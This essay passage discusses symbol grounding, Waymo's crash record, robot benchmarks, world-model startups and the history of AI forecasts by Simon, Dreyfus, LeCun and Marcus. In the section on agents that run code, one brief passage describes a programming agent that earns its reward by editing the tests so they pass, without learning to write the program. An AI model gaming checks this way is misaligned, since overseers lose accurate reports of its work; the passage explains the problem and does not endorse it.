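Engineers grade driving automation from level zero to level five. A level-four car drives itself within a limited area and under certain conditions, while a level-five car could drive anywhere a person could. No level-five car exists. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs a level-four taxi service in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. When the software can't determine what to do, it can send a question to remote staff, who may suggest a path, but the car still drives itself.

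Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The study is peer-reviewed, but its authors work for Waymo, and human crash rates are hard to estimate because people don't report every crash. The distance is also too short to compare deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so fewer than one would be expected from human drivers over 56.7 million miles.

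Driverless cars can have a low crash rate and still make strange mistakes. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing backwards at an angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted how the truck would move, and recalled the software to fix the error. Even a person who had never seen a truck towed that way would probably have kept clear of it. But after the fix, every car in the fleet had the improved software, whereas people have to learn from such mistakes individually.

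### The 10-year-old and the teenager

Yann LeCun used robots and cars in October 2026 to argue that AI still doesn't understand the real world. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* quotes him as saying that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can without any training, and that there are no level-five cars, though any teenager can learn to drive "in a few hours of practice". He concludes that language turned out to be easy to understand, unlike the real world.

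The evidence supports his point about the robots' ability. No model in RoboDojo came close to people, even after training on the benchmark's demonstrations, and success in a new home remains uncertain. But the 10-year-old has had ten years of practice with the same hands. According to The Decoder, Physical Intelligence says that π0.7 folded T-shirts 80% of the time on a type of arm for which it had no folding data, and that experienced operators using that arm for the first time did about as well. If so, people also lose some of their advantage when they have to use an unfamiliar arm.

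LeCun's comparison with a teenage driver mixes ability with speed of learning. A level-four car already does much of what the teenager learns to do, and may do it more safely within its area, since newly licensed teenagers crash far more often per mile than older drivers. The comparison is stronger as a claim about how fast each learns. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* puts the teenager's practice at about 20 hours, which is some 600 miles at 30 miles an hour, against millions of simulated miles for an AI system.

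Those 20 hours come after 16 years of walking, cycling and riding in cars. According to Financial Express, teenagers learn to drive quickly because they already know from this experience that steering into a wall will smash the car. A fairer comparison would be with a system that had also learned a lot before starting the new task. V-JEPA 2-AC needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings after V-JEPA 2 had trained on a million hours of video, although it learned only to reach, grasp and move a few objects.

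Speed of learning matters most where nobody has collected data in advance. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced that other companies could now use its latest models online. Customers upload their own recordings, and Physical Intelligence uses them to train the model further for the customer's task. The company says its latest models need less data for this than earlier ones. Such a service can produce many useful robots, but a system that needs new recordings for every job is not yet general in the way a child is.

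LeCun's own remedy, AI that predicts the consequences of its actions, doesn't yet have a clear lead over other approaches to controlling robots. RoboDojo included several models that predict future scenes as well as movements. The best of these, X-WAM, came fifth of 30 in the simulated tests, with a success rate of 3.83% against 8.80% for the leader. Such models do better in RoboArena, where *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* found several near the top. These results don't test LeCun's particular design, but they show that adding prediction isn't enough by itself.

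The robots' failures may have other causes too. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no model scored above 30% on any of the tasks of everyday judgement, and models with different designs failed in similar ways. This suggests a shared cause, perhaps in the training data. If so, more varied recordings might help as much as a new design.

### Agents that run code

A software agent can also learn the results of its actions. A programming agent, for example, writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward), argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this kind of learning will take AI beyond what people already know.

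They call a reward *grounded* if it depends on what happens. When raters mark a model's answers, the reward depends instead on what the raters think would work, so the model can't learn that an idea they dislike is a good one. An expert who marks a cake recipe after reading it is guessing how the cake will turn out, while someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was good. They cite AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs created by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks each proof. The program rejects a false step even if every mathematician would have approved it.

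This answers part of Cojocariu's complaint that a language model gets its connection to the world second-hand from its raters. Ma and Narayanan go further and count feedback from software tools as grounding. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an old report. The agent lists the files, deletes one and lists them again. The word "file" is then connected to something the agent can find and change, and if it deletes the wrong file, the next listing will show the error. The agent seems to have much the same kind of direct contact with files and error messages as Harnad's forager has with mushrooms.

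The objection is that the agent has no such contact with mushrooms. Harnad allows that people can learn new words from definitions made of words they have already grounded, but definitions made only of computer words, such as "file" and "error message", would not help anyone recognise a horse. An agent of this kind could ground the vocabulary of programming and parts of mathematics, but its words for physical things would be no better grounded than before. LeCun makes the related argument that AI does well at coding and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, while most of the real world is much less so.

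Silver and Sutton also count measurements of the physical world, such as a person's heart rate, as experience an agent can learn from. The sensor would provide part of the missing connection to the world, although a heart monitor gives an agent far less information than a hand or an eye does.

A reward can also depend on what happens in the environment and still encourage the wrong behavior. If a programming agent is rewarded when its tests pass, it can earn the reward by changing the tests. It then learns that test files can be edited, which is true of its environment, but not how to write the program.

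### Reliability and its causes

Daily use exposes a system to rare events that researchers wouldn't think to stage in a laboratory, such as a truck being towed backwards. The results show how reliable the system is under the conditions its operator has chosen and with the human help the operator provides. Waymo's crash rate therefore reflects the cars, the selected streets and the remote staff together, and it doesn't predict how safely the same cars would drive on an unmapped mountain road.

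Such results are much weaker evidence of why a system succeeds. In a kitchen where people only ever leave one object on the counter, π0.5 would have an excellent record even if it ignored every noun in the instructions. Galanti and colleagues found the weakness by keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction, which customers have little reason to do. Success rates can also hide how a robot did the job. *RoboInF* finds that a robot can complete a task while violating requirements about how to carry it out.

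Failures are often more informative. In RoboDojo's simulated key task, many models failed to pass the key from one hand to the other or to line it up, then made the inserting movement anyway. This suggests the models were continuing a learned sequence without checking the state of the world. But a failed trial isn't always evidence of missing grounding. In the real-world tests, DM0's control signals were so unstable that the robot moved erratically and sometimes needed someone to step in. With control that unstable, a robot can fail to lift the cup even when its model has identified the right one.

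## Whether current research addresses grounding

Most people who build robots and video models are trying to make them work, and few set out to answer Harnad's question of how a symbol could mean something to the system that uses it. A smaller group of researchers has worked explicitly on that question since 1990, and they disagree about whether anyone has answered it.

### A condition that no proposal met

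Harnad proposed a hybrid of a neural network and a symbol system, and other researchers followed with rival designs. *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a 2005 paper by the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, examined eight proposals, including Harnad's, and concluded that none had solved the problem.

They judged each proposal by what they call the *zero semantical commitment condition*. The robot may have its own cameras, motors, memory and learning procedures, but its builders may not build in any meanings in advance, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply their meanings later.

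In their view, Harnad's hybrid fails because of how the network gets its categories. Suppose a robot with a camera must learn the category "quadruped animal". If people train the network on labelled examples, they have already decided what counts as a quadruped. If the network sorts pictures without labels, its designers still choose which features it responds to, and someone has to check whether the groups make sense.

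Taddeo and Floridi make a similar objection to an experiment with Kismet, a robotic head at MIT. A trainer showed Kismet a green object, said "green", and then hid the object until the robot made a similar sound. They argue that the trainer supplied the connection between the word and the object, so the lesson was not very different from uploading a table of words. They also think Kismet would treat "green" as a name for that one object, much as somebody might call a black dog Blackie, and wouldn't apply it to other green things.

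Taddeo and Floridi later proposed their own solution, in which a symbol's meaning begins as an internal state tied to something the robot does. Müller (2015) argues in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that it also fails. If the robot has no goals, nothing it does counts as a success or a mistake, and it uses symbols no more than a sunflower does when it turns towards the light. If it does have goals, the condition rules the solution out, because goals make one use of a symbol better than another.

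A human child would also have trouble meeting the condition, because babies are born with dispositions that help them learn a language, and adults teach them the words. Taddeo and Floridi accept this for people because a child joins a language that already exists, while they are asking how an artificial system could begin to have meanings at all. That is a reasonable philosophical question, but a condition that children don't meet in an ordinary upbringing can't be used to judge whether machines are catching up with them.

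### Robots that invented words

Luc Steels, an AI researcher in Brussels and Paris, tried to show how meanings could begin. He wanted robots to come up with both categories and words on their own. He didn't think connecting words to things was the difficult part. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could already obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner, but its designers had worked out by hand what "big" and "pyramid" should mean to it. Training on labelled examples didn't satisfy Steels either, since people still choose the examples and provide the words.

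Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what’s next?*, describes a guessing game he and his colleagues ran with humanoid robots. The robots started with no words or colour categories.

1. Two robots walk up to a table with colour samples on it. A random draw makes one of them the speaker, and it picks a sample.
2. The speaker looks for a colour category that fits this sample and none of the others. A category is a region around a typical colour. If no category works, the speaker adds a new one.
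3. The speaker says its word for the category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima".
4. The hearer looks up the category it has linked to that word and points to the sample that fits.
5. The speaker signals whether this was the right sample. After a success, the robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure they weaken the link, and a hearer that didn't know the word uses the feedback to guess what it meant.

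Suppose some robots call red "wabado" and others call it "bolima". If "wabado" happens to succeed slightly more often at first, the robots use it more, which gives it more chances to succeed, until they all say "wabado".

The researchers could load different agents into the same robot body, so they could run groups with more agents than they had robots. A group of 20 agents eventually won almost every game, and their colour categories became more alike. Agents that only practised telling colours apart, without naming them, got good at it but ended up with much more varied categories. The conversations had therefore made both the agents' vocabulary and their categories more similar.

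Steels concluded that the symbol grounding problem was solved, in the fairly narrow sense that researchers now understood enough to set up experiments in which groups of agents develop shared symbols connected to the world. He left out words such as "serendipity" and "holy water", which no test of appearance could ground. He also wrote that he had produced no evidence that people develop language in this way.

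### Objections to Steels

Müller objects mainly to the word "success". The researchers decided that the robots should agree on a sample, the programmers chose the settings that made agreement likely, and nothing was at stake for the robots. Müller grants that the system partly models what language does, but points out that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk.

John Searle compared understanding to lactation because he thought both depend on a particular biochemistry. Steels replies that some things depend on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Money is one example, since the economy kept going when several European countries replaced their coins and notes with the euro. Robots can have meaning if it is like money, but can only model it if it is like milk. The colour game can't show which comparison is right, because the robots would behave the same way in either case.

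The game also falls short of a standard that Steels sets elsewhere in the same chapter, that researchers can call the problem solved only if they understand, at least in principle, how individuals choose meanings worth expressing, come to take different points of view, and combine meanings. The robots distinguished colours because researchers had put them in a game about colours. Steels cites another experiment that meets more of these conditions, in which robots developed words for space and learned to take one another's perspective. Four years later, in *Tackling the symbol grounding problem*, Steels (2012) took the more cautious position that only some aspects of the problem were solved. Bringsjord (2015) disagreed with the original claim in the title of his paper, *The symbol grounding problem ... remains unsolved*, which appeared in the same journal issue as Müller's.

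Angelo Cangelosi works in *developmental robotics*, in which researchers try to have robots acquire abilities roughly as children do. His 2011 paper, *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, divides the problem into three parts.

- How can an agent link symbols to things in the world?
- How can it link symbols to one another, as grammar does?
- How can a group come to share its symbols?

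He thought researchers had made a lot of progress on the first and third questions. In his own simulations, agents foraged for mushrooms and had to avoid toadstools, and over many generations they evolved shared signals for the two. On the second question, he thought the problem had "not really been solved at all". He also asked why, if Steels was right, nobody had built a robot that could learn language as children do.

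Language models have almost the opposite strengths to the robots of 2011, because they learn from human text how words relate to one another. A robot that uses a language model to choose its next step can also link words to things. Cangelosi would probably not call this a solution, because he wanted agents to develop the relations between symbols by themselves. But for somebody who wants a useful robot, the language model supplies what he found missing in 2011.

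### What researchers are doing now

Researchers have continued the work on grounding that Harnad began. The European Union funded two projects that Cangelosi coordinated, ITALK and the doctoral network RobotDoC. The survey *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the grounding problem ill-posed because the problem assumes that a machine already has a system of symbols that somebody must then connect to the world. It recommends starting with the symbols that people use with one another. More recently, Oka explicitly tested language models on the grounding problem, although the test had serious flaws, and other researchers have traced how a network links a word to a thing during training.

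Counting papers would be a poor way to measure the size of this effort, because a search for "grounding" would also find papers about drawing boxes around objects in photographs and about chatbots that cite documents. Some research close to Harnad's question is small. For example, the BabyLM track with images attracted only three teams.

Far more people and money are going into systems that deal with the physical world. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that a growing number of entrepreneurs are turning from language models to world models. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris. Louis Castricato left his studies at Brown University after more than seven years of research on language models, because he thought only applications were left to work on. His company, Overworld,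 builds video-game worlds that change as a character moves through them. These invented worlds don't correspond to real places, so not everything called world-model research is research on grounding.

The largest deal so far involves World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024 to build models of three-dimensional scenes. The company had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. Oreskovic's *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports that the chipmaker AMD agreed in September to buy it for $8.2 billion. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) gives the same price for the completed purchase. However, AMD paid in shares, and Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) cites an estimate that they were worth about $8.0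 billion when the deal closed on 13 November.

Investors have also backed companies that make software for robots. Cadena 3's *Generalist, la startup de robótica, alcanza una valoración de 3 mil millones* reports valuations of $14 billion for Skild AI, $11 billion for Physical Intelligence and $3 billion for Generalist, which raised $600 million in its latest round. By late October 2026, Physical Intelligence was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion and hoped to raise at least $1 billion, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026).

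Spending shows effort, not progress. A valuation is weaker evidence still, because it estimates what a company is worth, not what it spends on research. Physical Intelligence's valuation could nearly double in a few months without its robots getting any better at tasks such as hanging up mugs. Buyers also have other motives. AMD wants to know what future models will need from its chips, and it competes with Nvidia, which already offers its own world models. Investors also disagree about the prospects. Cadena 3 reports that some think a truly general robot model could still be years away, because robots have nothing like the internet's supply of text to learn from.

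### The case that the field avoids the problem

All this activity is compatible with a more careful version of the complaint. In *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now*, Larson (2026) says of the grounding problem, "We've mostly routed around it." He argues that AI researchers haven't solved the problem but have stopped treating it as central, because large collections of text and images seem to make a solution unnecessary. Like Cojocariu, he thinks that a machine trained on such collections gets its contact with the world second-hand, from people.

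Larson says that such a system lacks a way to fix what a word refers to and keep it fixed as things move and change. A person can call a cup "my cup", turn it round, put it in a cupboard and still mean the same cup. He expects such systems to do worse in slightly unusual physical situations, such as a container with an odd opening, and he doesn't think more data of the same kind will help. He also thinks neuroscience can't provide the missing theory, because it explains how the brain processes edges and movement but not how a thought comes to be about a particular cup.

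Results from robots support part of Larson's argument, since robots succeed less often in unfamiliar surroundings. But he also writes that self-driving cars don't work, which Waymo's driverless taxis contradict. His description of the field as relying on "static" text and images leaves out systems that learn from the results of actions, such as V-JEPA 2-AC and robots trained partly on failed attempts. These systems are limited forms of what he says the field is missing.

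Larson's complaint is stronger when applied to theory. An engineer can add a camera to a language model and get it to name cups correctly without anyone having explained what makes the word "cup" about cups. This is close to what Harnad warned against in 1990. Müller describes the result as a stand-off in which philosophers tell AI researchers that they will fail because the problem is unsolved, and the researchers answer that they don't care and are doing fine.

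The researchers have a point, because a working machine can come before the theory that explains it. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for over a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. The theory still mattered because it set an upper limit on an engine's efficiency. Without a theory of meaning, engineers may keep improving their robots, but they can't similarly calculate how much improvement their methods allow.

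### Progress as a side effect

Another possible reply to Larson is that research can reduce a problem without aiming at it. The person who opened the online discussion about GPT-4 had expected grounding to arrive this way, in a system that first learned to predict physical events, then formed the idea of an object, and only then learned words for what it already knew, much as a child does. GPT-4 instead acquired many of the abilities in question through training mostly on text, which prompted the remark in the same discussion that people had been wrong about which problems needed grounding solved first.

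If that is right, the argument from neglect is much weaker. The system that Galanti and colleagues built can help a robot find an ingredient for ratatouille, though few people who trained language models were trying to make that possible.

The side-effect argument works best for abilities that text describes well, which may not include handling a wet glass. Training also has to reward the ability, or it may remain unreliable. And the argument can become as hard to refute as the complaint it answers if its supporters treat every improvement as a sign that grounding is on its way and every failure as a sign only that it hasn't arrived yet. The argument is more useful when it includes a prediction of which ability should improve next without anyone working on it directly.

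### The two forms of the premise

The premise that no current research addresses grounding is false. Researchers study visual grounding, sensorimotor grounding and reference, and some of them have worked on Harnad's version of the problem for more than three decades. A weaker claim, that no large company has a programme to produce a theory of meaning, may well be true, but it supports the rest of the argument only if a machine needs such a theory before it can do what people do.

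The truth of the weak form, that the work has got nowhere, depends on which problem it refers to. Müller separates an easy problem, how to reproduce in machines what meaning lets people do, from a hard one, how physical processes give rise to meaning and to the experience of understanding. Researchers have clearly made progress on the easy problem. Steels's robots could name colours on a table in 2008, and robots can now follow instructions about objects they haven't practised with, though far less reliably than people can. Robots also got better at grasping when V-JEPA 2.1 replaced its predecessor.

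Taddeo and Floridi called the hard problem of grounding unsolved in 2005, as did Bringsjord in 2015 and Larson in 2026, although AI systems changed greatly over that period. One explanation is that the work on these systems has left the problem untouched. The other is that the judgment doesn't depend on what the systems can do, in which case it is a poor basis for predicting what they will be able to do next.

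## How past predictions about AI turned out

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and for almost as long critics have named things that no machine would do. Most of the optimists' dates have passed without human-level AI, and some of the critics' claims proved wrong within months.

### Forecasts with a date

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

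Simon's best-known forecast was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AGIRecord's *simon-1965* credits it to the 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while *This week in The History of AI* credits it to the 1960 book *The New Science of Management Decision*. The deadline was therefore 1985 or 1980, and the forecast failed either way. A 2016 review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy suggests that such optimism arose partly because some early researchers thought it would be fairly easy to find out how the human mind works.

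Carmakers had working prototypes and still got their dates wrong. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have large numbers of cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021. In 2022 it stopped funding the company that was writing the software. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in 2025. But Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, so a prediction that such a taxi would merely exist somewhere by 2021 would have been right.

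Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still needed radiologists after the five years were up. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so a program could match them at reading scans without replacing them.

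### Always twenty years away

A few famous failures are weak evidence about forecasts in general, since people remember the embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI*. Two researchers had searched the literature for them and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year, so a prediction of AI between 2020 and 2040, for example, became 2030.

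Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. Of 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of 33 that they classed as non-expert. One explanation is that a twenty-year forecast is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but too distant for a mistake to damage their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that AI researchers expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

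Armstrong and Sotala found the same pattern in 15 forecasts that had already failed, and took this as a sign that the newer forecasts suffered from the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only forecasts with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures were bound to be mostly short-range. A 1970 forecast that AI was sixty years away, for example, could not have been among them.

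The finding that experts did no better than anyone else turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record whether a forecaster was an expert. One column recorded whether a forecast relied on "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on what experts thought. The 62 forecasts with that label had been treated as the expert forecasts, so an expert who gave reasons counted as a non-expert. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Sotala confirmed the error in a post with the same title (2016) and pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

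Armstrong then supplied new figures, using the kind of work the forecasters did.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Every group except the last still favors predictions of about twenty years, though Armstrong calls the data incredibly sparse. The groups now differ a good deal, but that doesn't show which of them knows more. People who expect general intelligence soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists this as a probable source of bias towards early dates, along with the greater chance that an optimistic forecast gets published. It concludes that forecasts about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

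A survey avoids some of this bias because it includes people who would never have published a forecast. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists when human-level AI would arrive, and most seem to have expected it after 2014. The typical computer scientist of the time may therefore have been much more cautious than Simon. Armstrong and Sotala's data count the whole survey as a single forecast.

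The record is also lopsided because nobody has built a machine that everyone accepts as generally intelligent, so the only forecasts that can have failed are those that said one would exist by now. Someone who said in 1990 that it was a century away can't have been proved wrong yet. The optimists' failures show that early dates are unreliable, but they are not evidence that the sceptics' dates are any better.

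Armstrong and Sotala explain why it is hard to predict when general machine intelligence will arrive. Experts predict well when they get quick feedback on earlier guesses, and people who forecast general intelligence get almost none. The difficulty also depends on whether the remaining work is *grind* or *insight*. Grind is work that more money and effort will eventually finish, and project managers estimate it reasonably well. Insight requires an idea nobody has had yet. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture, because they know they can't.

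People who make the argument from grounding usually say that machines need a new insight. If they are right, they have good reason to distrust anyone who promises general intelligence in five years. But they have no basis for saying that it will take decades, because nobody can predict when someone will have that insight.

Forecasts of particular tasks are more useful, since they can turn out too early or too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* takes the dates by which AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to manage various tasks and compares them with what happened. The researchers expected a program that could write simple sorting algorithms in Python in 2026, and one appeared in 2021. Good answers to open-ended factual questions came in 2022, four years early. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans in about 2021, but none had done so when Asterisk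 published the comparison. Each date is when the researchers thought success would be as likely as not, so some misses in both directions are no surprise. Still, several of the tasks that machines managed early involve only text or code, while folding laundry requires handling physical objects.

### Four things machines could not do

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) partly in reply to Simon. He divided intelligent activity into four areas. In his view, computers could handle rote association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal problems, such as noughts and crosses. They would manage the third area, which included chess and Go, "to only a small extent". The fourth, which included solving riddles and translating ordinary language, was "totally intractable". He thought significant progress in the last two areas would need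 an entirely different sort of computer, and the only example he knew of was the brain.

Dreyfus's main reason was that the meaning of a word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings depend on that word. People leave the meanings a little vague until they need to settle them. A digital computer, Dreyfus argued, has to fix the exact meanings of all the words before it can fix any one of them, so the process is circular.

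Digital computers have since done most of what Dreyfus thought they couldn't. He wrote that no program could play even amateur chess. Within two years he had lost to one, written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, in a game arranged by the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, reports that Dreyfus complained of being misquoted, saying he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Machine translation is now good enough for millions of people to use daily, and the systems that do it learn mainly from text.

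Dreyfus was partly right, though. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that language and pattern recognition might need a machine whose individual components don't have simple, easily described functions. That is a fair description of a neural network, the technology behind AlphaGo and modern translation systems. Nobody got good translation out of hand-written rules, but Dreyfus wrongly thought that digital computers could only follow such rules.

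Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied Dreyfus's paper as one of five cases. They were impressed that an outsider had seen so early that language would be hard for computers and that the optimism of 1965 would fade. They thought his main error was pushing his points to extremes, such as claiming that the boundary was near. A reader of Armstrong's announcement of the study objected that they had probably picked Dreyfus because he was partly right. A philosopher who was equally confident in 1965 but wrong about everything would be less likely to appear in such a study.

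Bender and Koller, who used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that text alone can't teach meaning, tried two prompts on OpenAI's GPT-2 for their 2020 paper. One was a plea for help from someone who has only some sticks and is being chased by a bear, and the other was "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 failed at both, and they argued that no pure language model could do the sum. In May 2020, a few weeks before they presented the paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters and had also trained only on text. Given a few worked examples, GPT-3 got essentially every two-digit addition right but only about 9% of five-digit ones, so it had probably not learned the general method. Text-only models now also give sensible advice about bears, so the kind of model Bender and Koller were writing about can handle both prompts. This doesn't refute their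 claim that such a model doesn't learn meaning, because that claim doesn't depend on the answers.

In a January 2022 podcast interview, Yann LeCun predicted that a text-trained model, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it. He said he believed that no text in the world explained this. Within about a year, text-only models such as GPT-3.5 were giving the right answer. His claim about text was also wrong as stated, since physics textbooks contain many examples of blocks resting on moving surfaces. The example's fame may have helped the models, but they also answer many similar, less well-known questions. His broader claim that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world has not been refuted, and the poor results of robots are some evidence for it.

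The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called human-level AI "likely decades away" in a 2022 Scientific American essay. It is too early to know whether that forecast is right. The essay also lists failures of AI systems at the time.

- DALL-E 2, an image generator, couldn't distinguish a red cube on a blue cube from a blue cube on a red one.
- Google's Imagen, asked for a horse riding an astronaut, drew astronauts riding horses.
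- GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic.
- A Tesla on autopilot drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign until the driver stepped in.

By 2025, image generators could draw a horse riding an astronaut. These systems train on pictures, so their success doesn't show what a system can learn from text alone. Language models were by then solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which are far harder than basic arithmetic. Marcus also listed driverless cars among the products that companies had publicised but never delivered, and Waymo has since delivered some. He warned that investment would dry up unless developers made AI reliable and able to cope with unusual cases, but investment has so far grown enormously.

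Marcus presented the failures on his list as symptoms of two underlying problems, unreliability and trouble with unusual circumstances. He did not claim that any particular failure would last, and developers can fix one without solving the problem behind it. His account of the underlying problems has held up better than his examples. More than a year after the essay, Waymo cars hit a truck that was being towed backwards, which is the kind of error he described.

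### What a passed example shows

GPT-3's success at adding two numbers did not refute Bender and Koller's theory that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. The prediction that it would fail also depended on a second claim, that answering correctly requires understanding the meaning. Its success shows that at least one of the two claims is wrong, and a defender can give up the second claim and keep the theory. Harnad takes this position when he says that a chatbot can pass a verbal test by cheating.

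That move isn't dishonest the first time, but it becomes a problem when somebody keeps making it. Suppose you think a theory is 80% likely to be true, or odds of 4 to 1. A model has a 20% chance of passing a certain new test if the theory is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. A pass is three times as likely if the theory is false, so it cuts the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%. After a second pass the odds are 4 to 9, and after a third they are 4 to 27, or about 13%. No single test refuted the theory, but the three passes together make it unlikely.

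The calculation works only if the proponents made their predictions in advance, the tests are independent, and the answers were not in the training data. Three questions about objects on tables, for example, are closer to one test than to three. The calculation must also include the predictions that held. The public record of these is poor, because people like to post screenshots of a model doing what an expert called impossible but rarely post that it still can't do something else.

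The defender also has to accept that the theory implied a higher chance of failure than its rivals did. If a theory gives a model the same chance of passing as its rivals do, no number of passes will count against it. But it then gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at anything, so it can't support a claim that general intelligence is decades away.

Papert put a similar dilemma to Dreyfus after the chess game. Dreyfus could say that he had been wrong about chess but that his general theory was still right. He would then have to say whether the mistake was a personal slip or came from his method. If it came from his method, his conclusions about translation were in doubt too.

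Bender and Koller and LeCun all imagined something that text leaves out and concluded that no text-trained model of any size could supply it. Papert complained that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. Bender and Koller similarly generalized from GPT-2 to all pure language models. Reasoning from what text leaves out has a bad record on questions that a model can answer in words, and predictions that rely on it deserve much less confidence than they did in 2020. Predictions that robots will struggle with physical work have held up much better, and a chatbot's answers about friction are not evidence that it could carry a phone across a room.

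### How far away it looks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, puts almost no value on experts' intuitions about when a breakthrough will come. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that experts who say "fifty years" are reporting that they don't see how to build the technology, and that they would feel the same way two years before a breakthrough. Only the people closest to success know better, he argues, because everyone else judges by their own knowledge. He adds that researchers judge difficulty by their current tools, even though tools improve quickly. By his rough estimate, one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years earlier.

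He supports this with stories from the history of technology. In one, Wilbur Wright tells his brother in 1901 that powered flight is fifty years away, two years before they fly. Wilbur told the story himself in a speech in Paris in 1908, but he was recalling a remark from seven years earlier, and another version has him saying "a thousand years". When he made the remark, he had just come back from testing a glider that produced about a third of the lift he had calculated. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and found better figures for designing wings, and by the end of 1902 they had a glider they could steer. Wilbur was the person best placed to predict powered flight, and he was badly wrong two years before it happened, but a year later he probably no longer thought it was fifty years away.

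In another, the physicist Ernest Rutherford calls the idea of getting net energy from atomic fission "moonshine" in 1933. Rutherford did use the word, in a speech in Leicester that September, but he was talking about bombarding atoms with particles, since nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Bombardment used far more energy than it released, and he was right that it was a hopeless source of power. His mistake was to generalise from the one method he knew. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a different method, a chain reaction. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the speech, so the story doesn't show an expert misjudging how far off success was shortly before it came.

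Yudkowsky adds that in 1939 Enrico Fermi, who built that reactor, thought there was a 90% chance that a chain reaction was impossible. Szilard recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Yudkowsky also mentions a fifty-year estimate by Fermi, but says he didn't keep the source.

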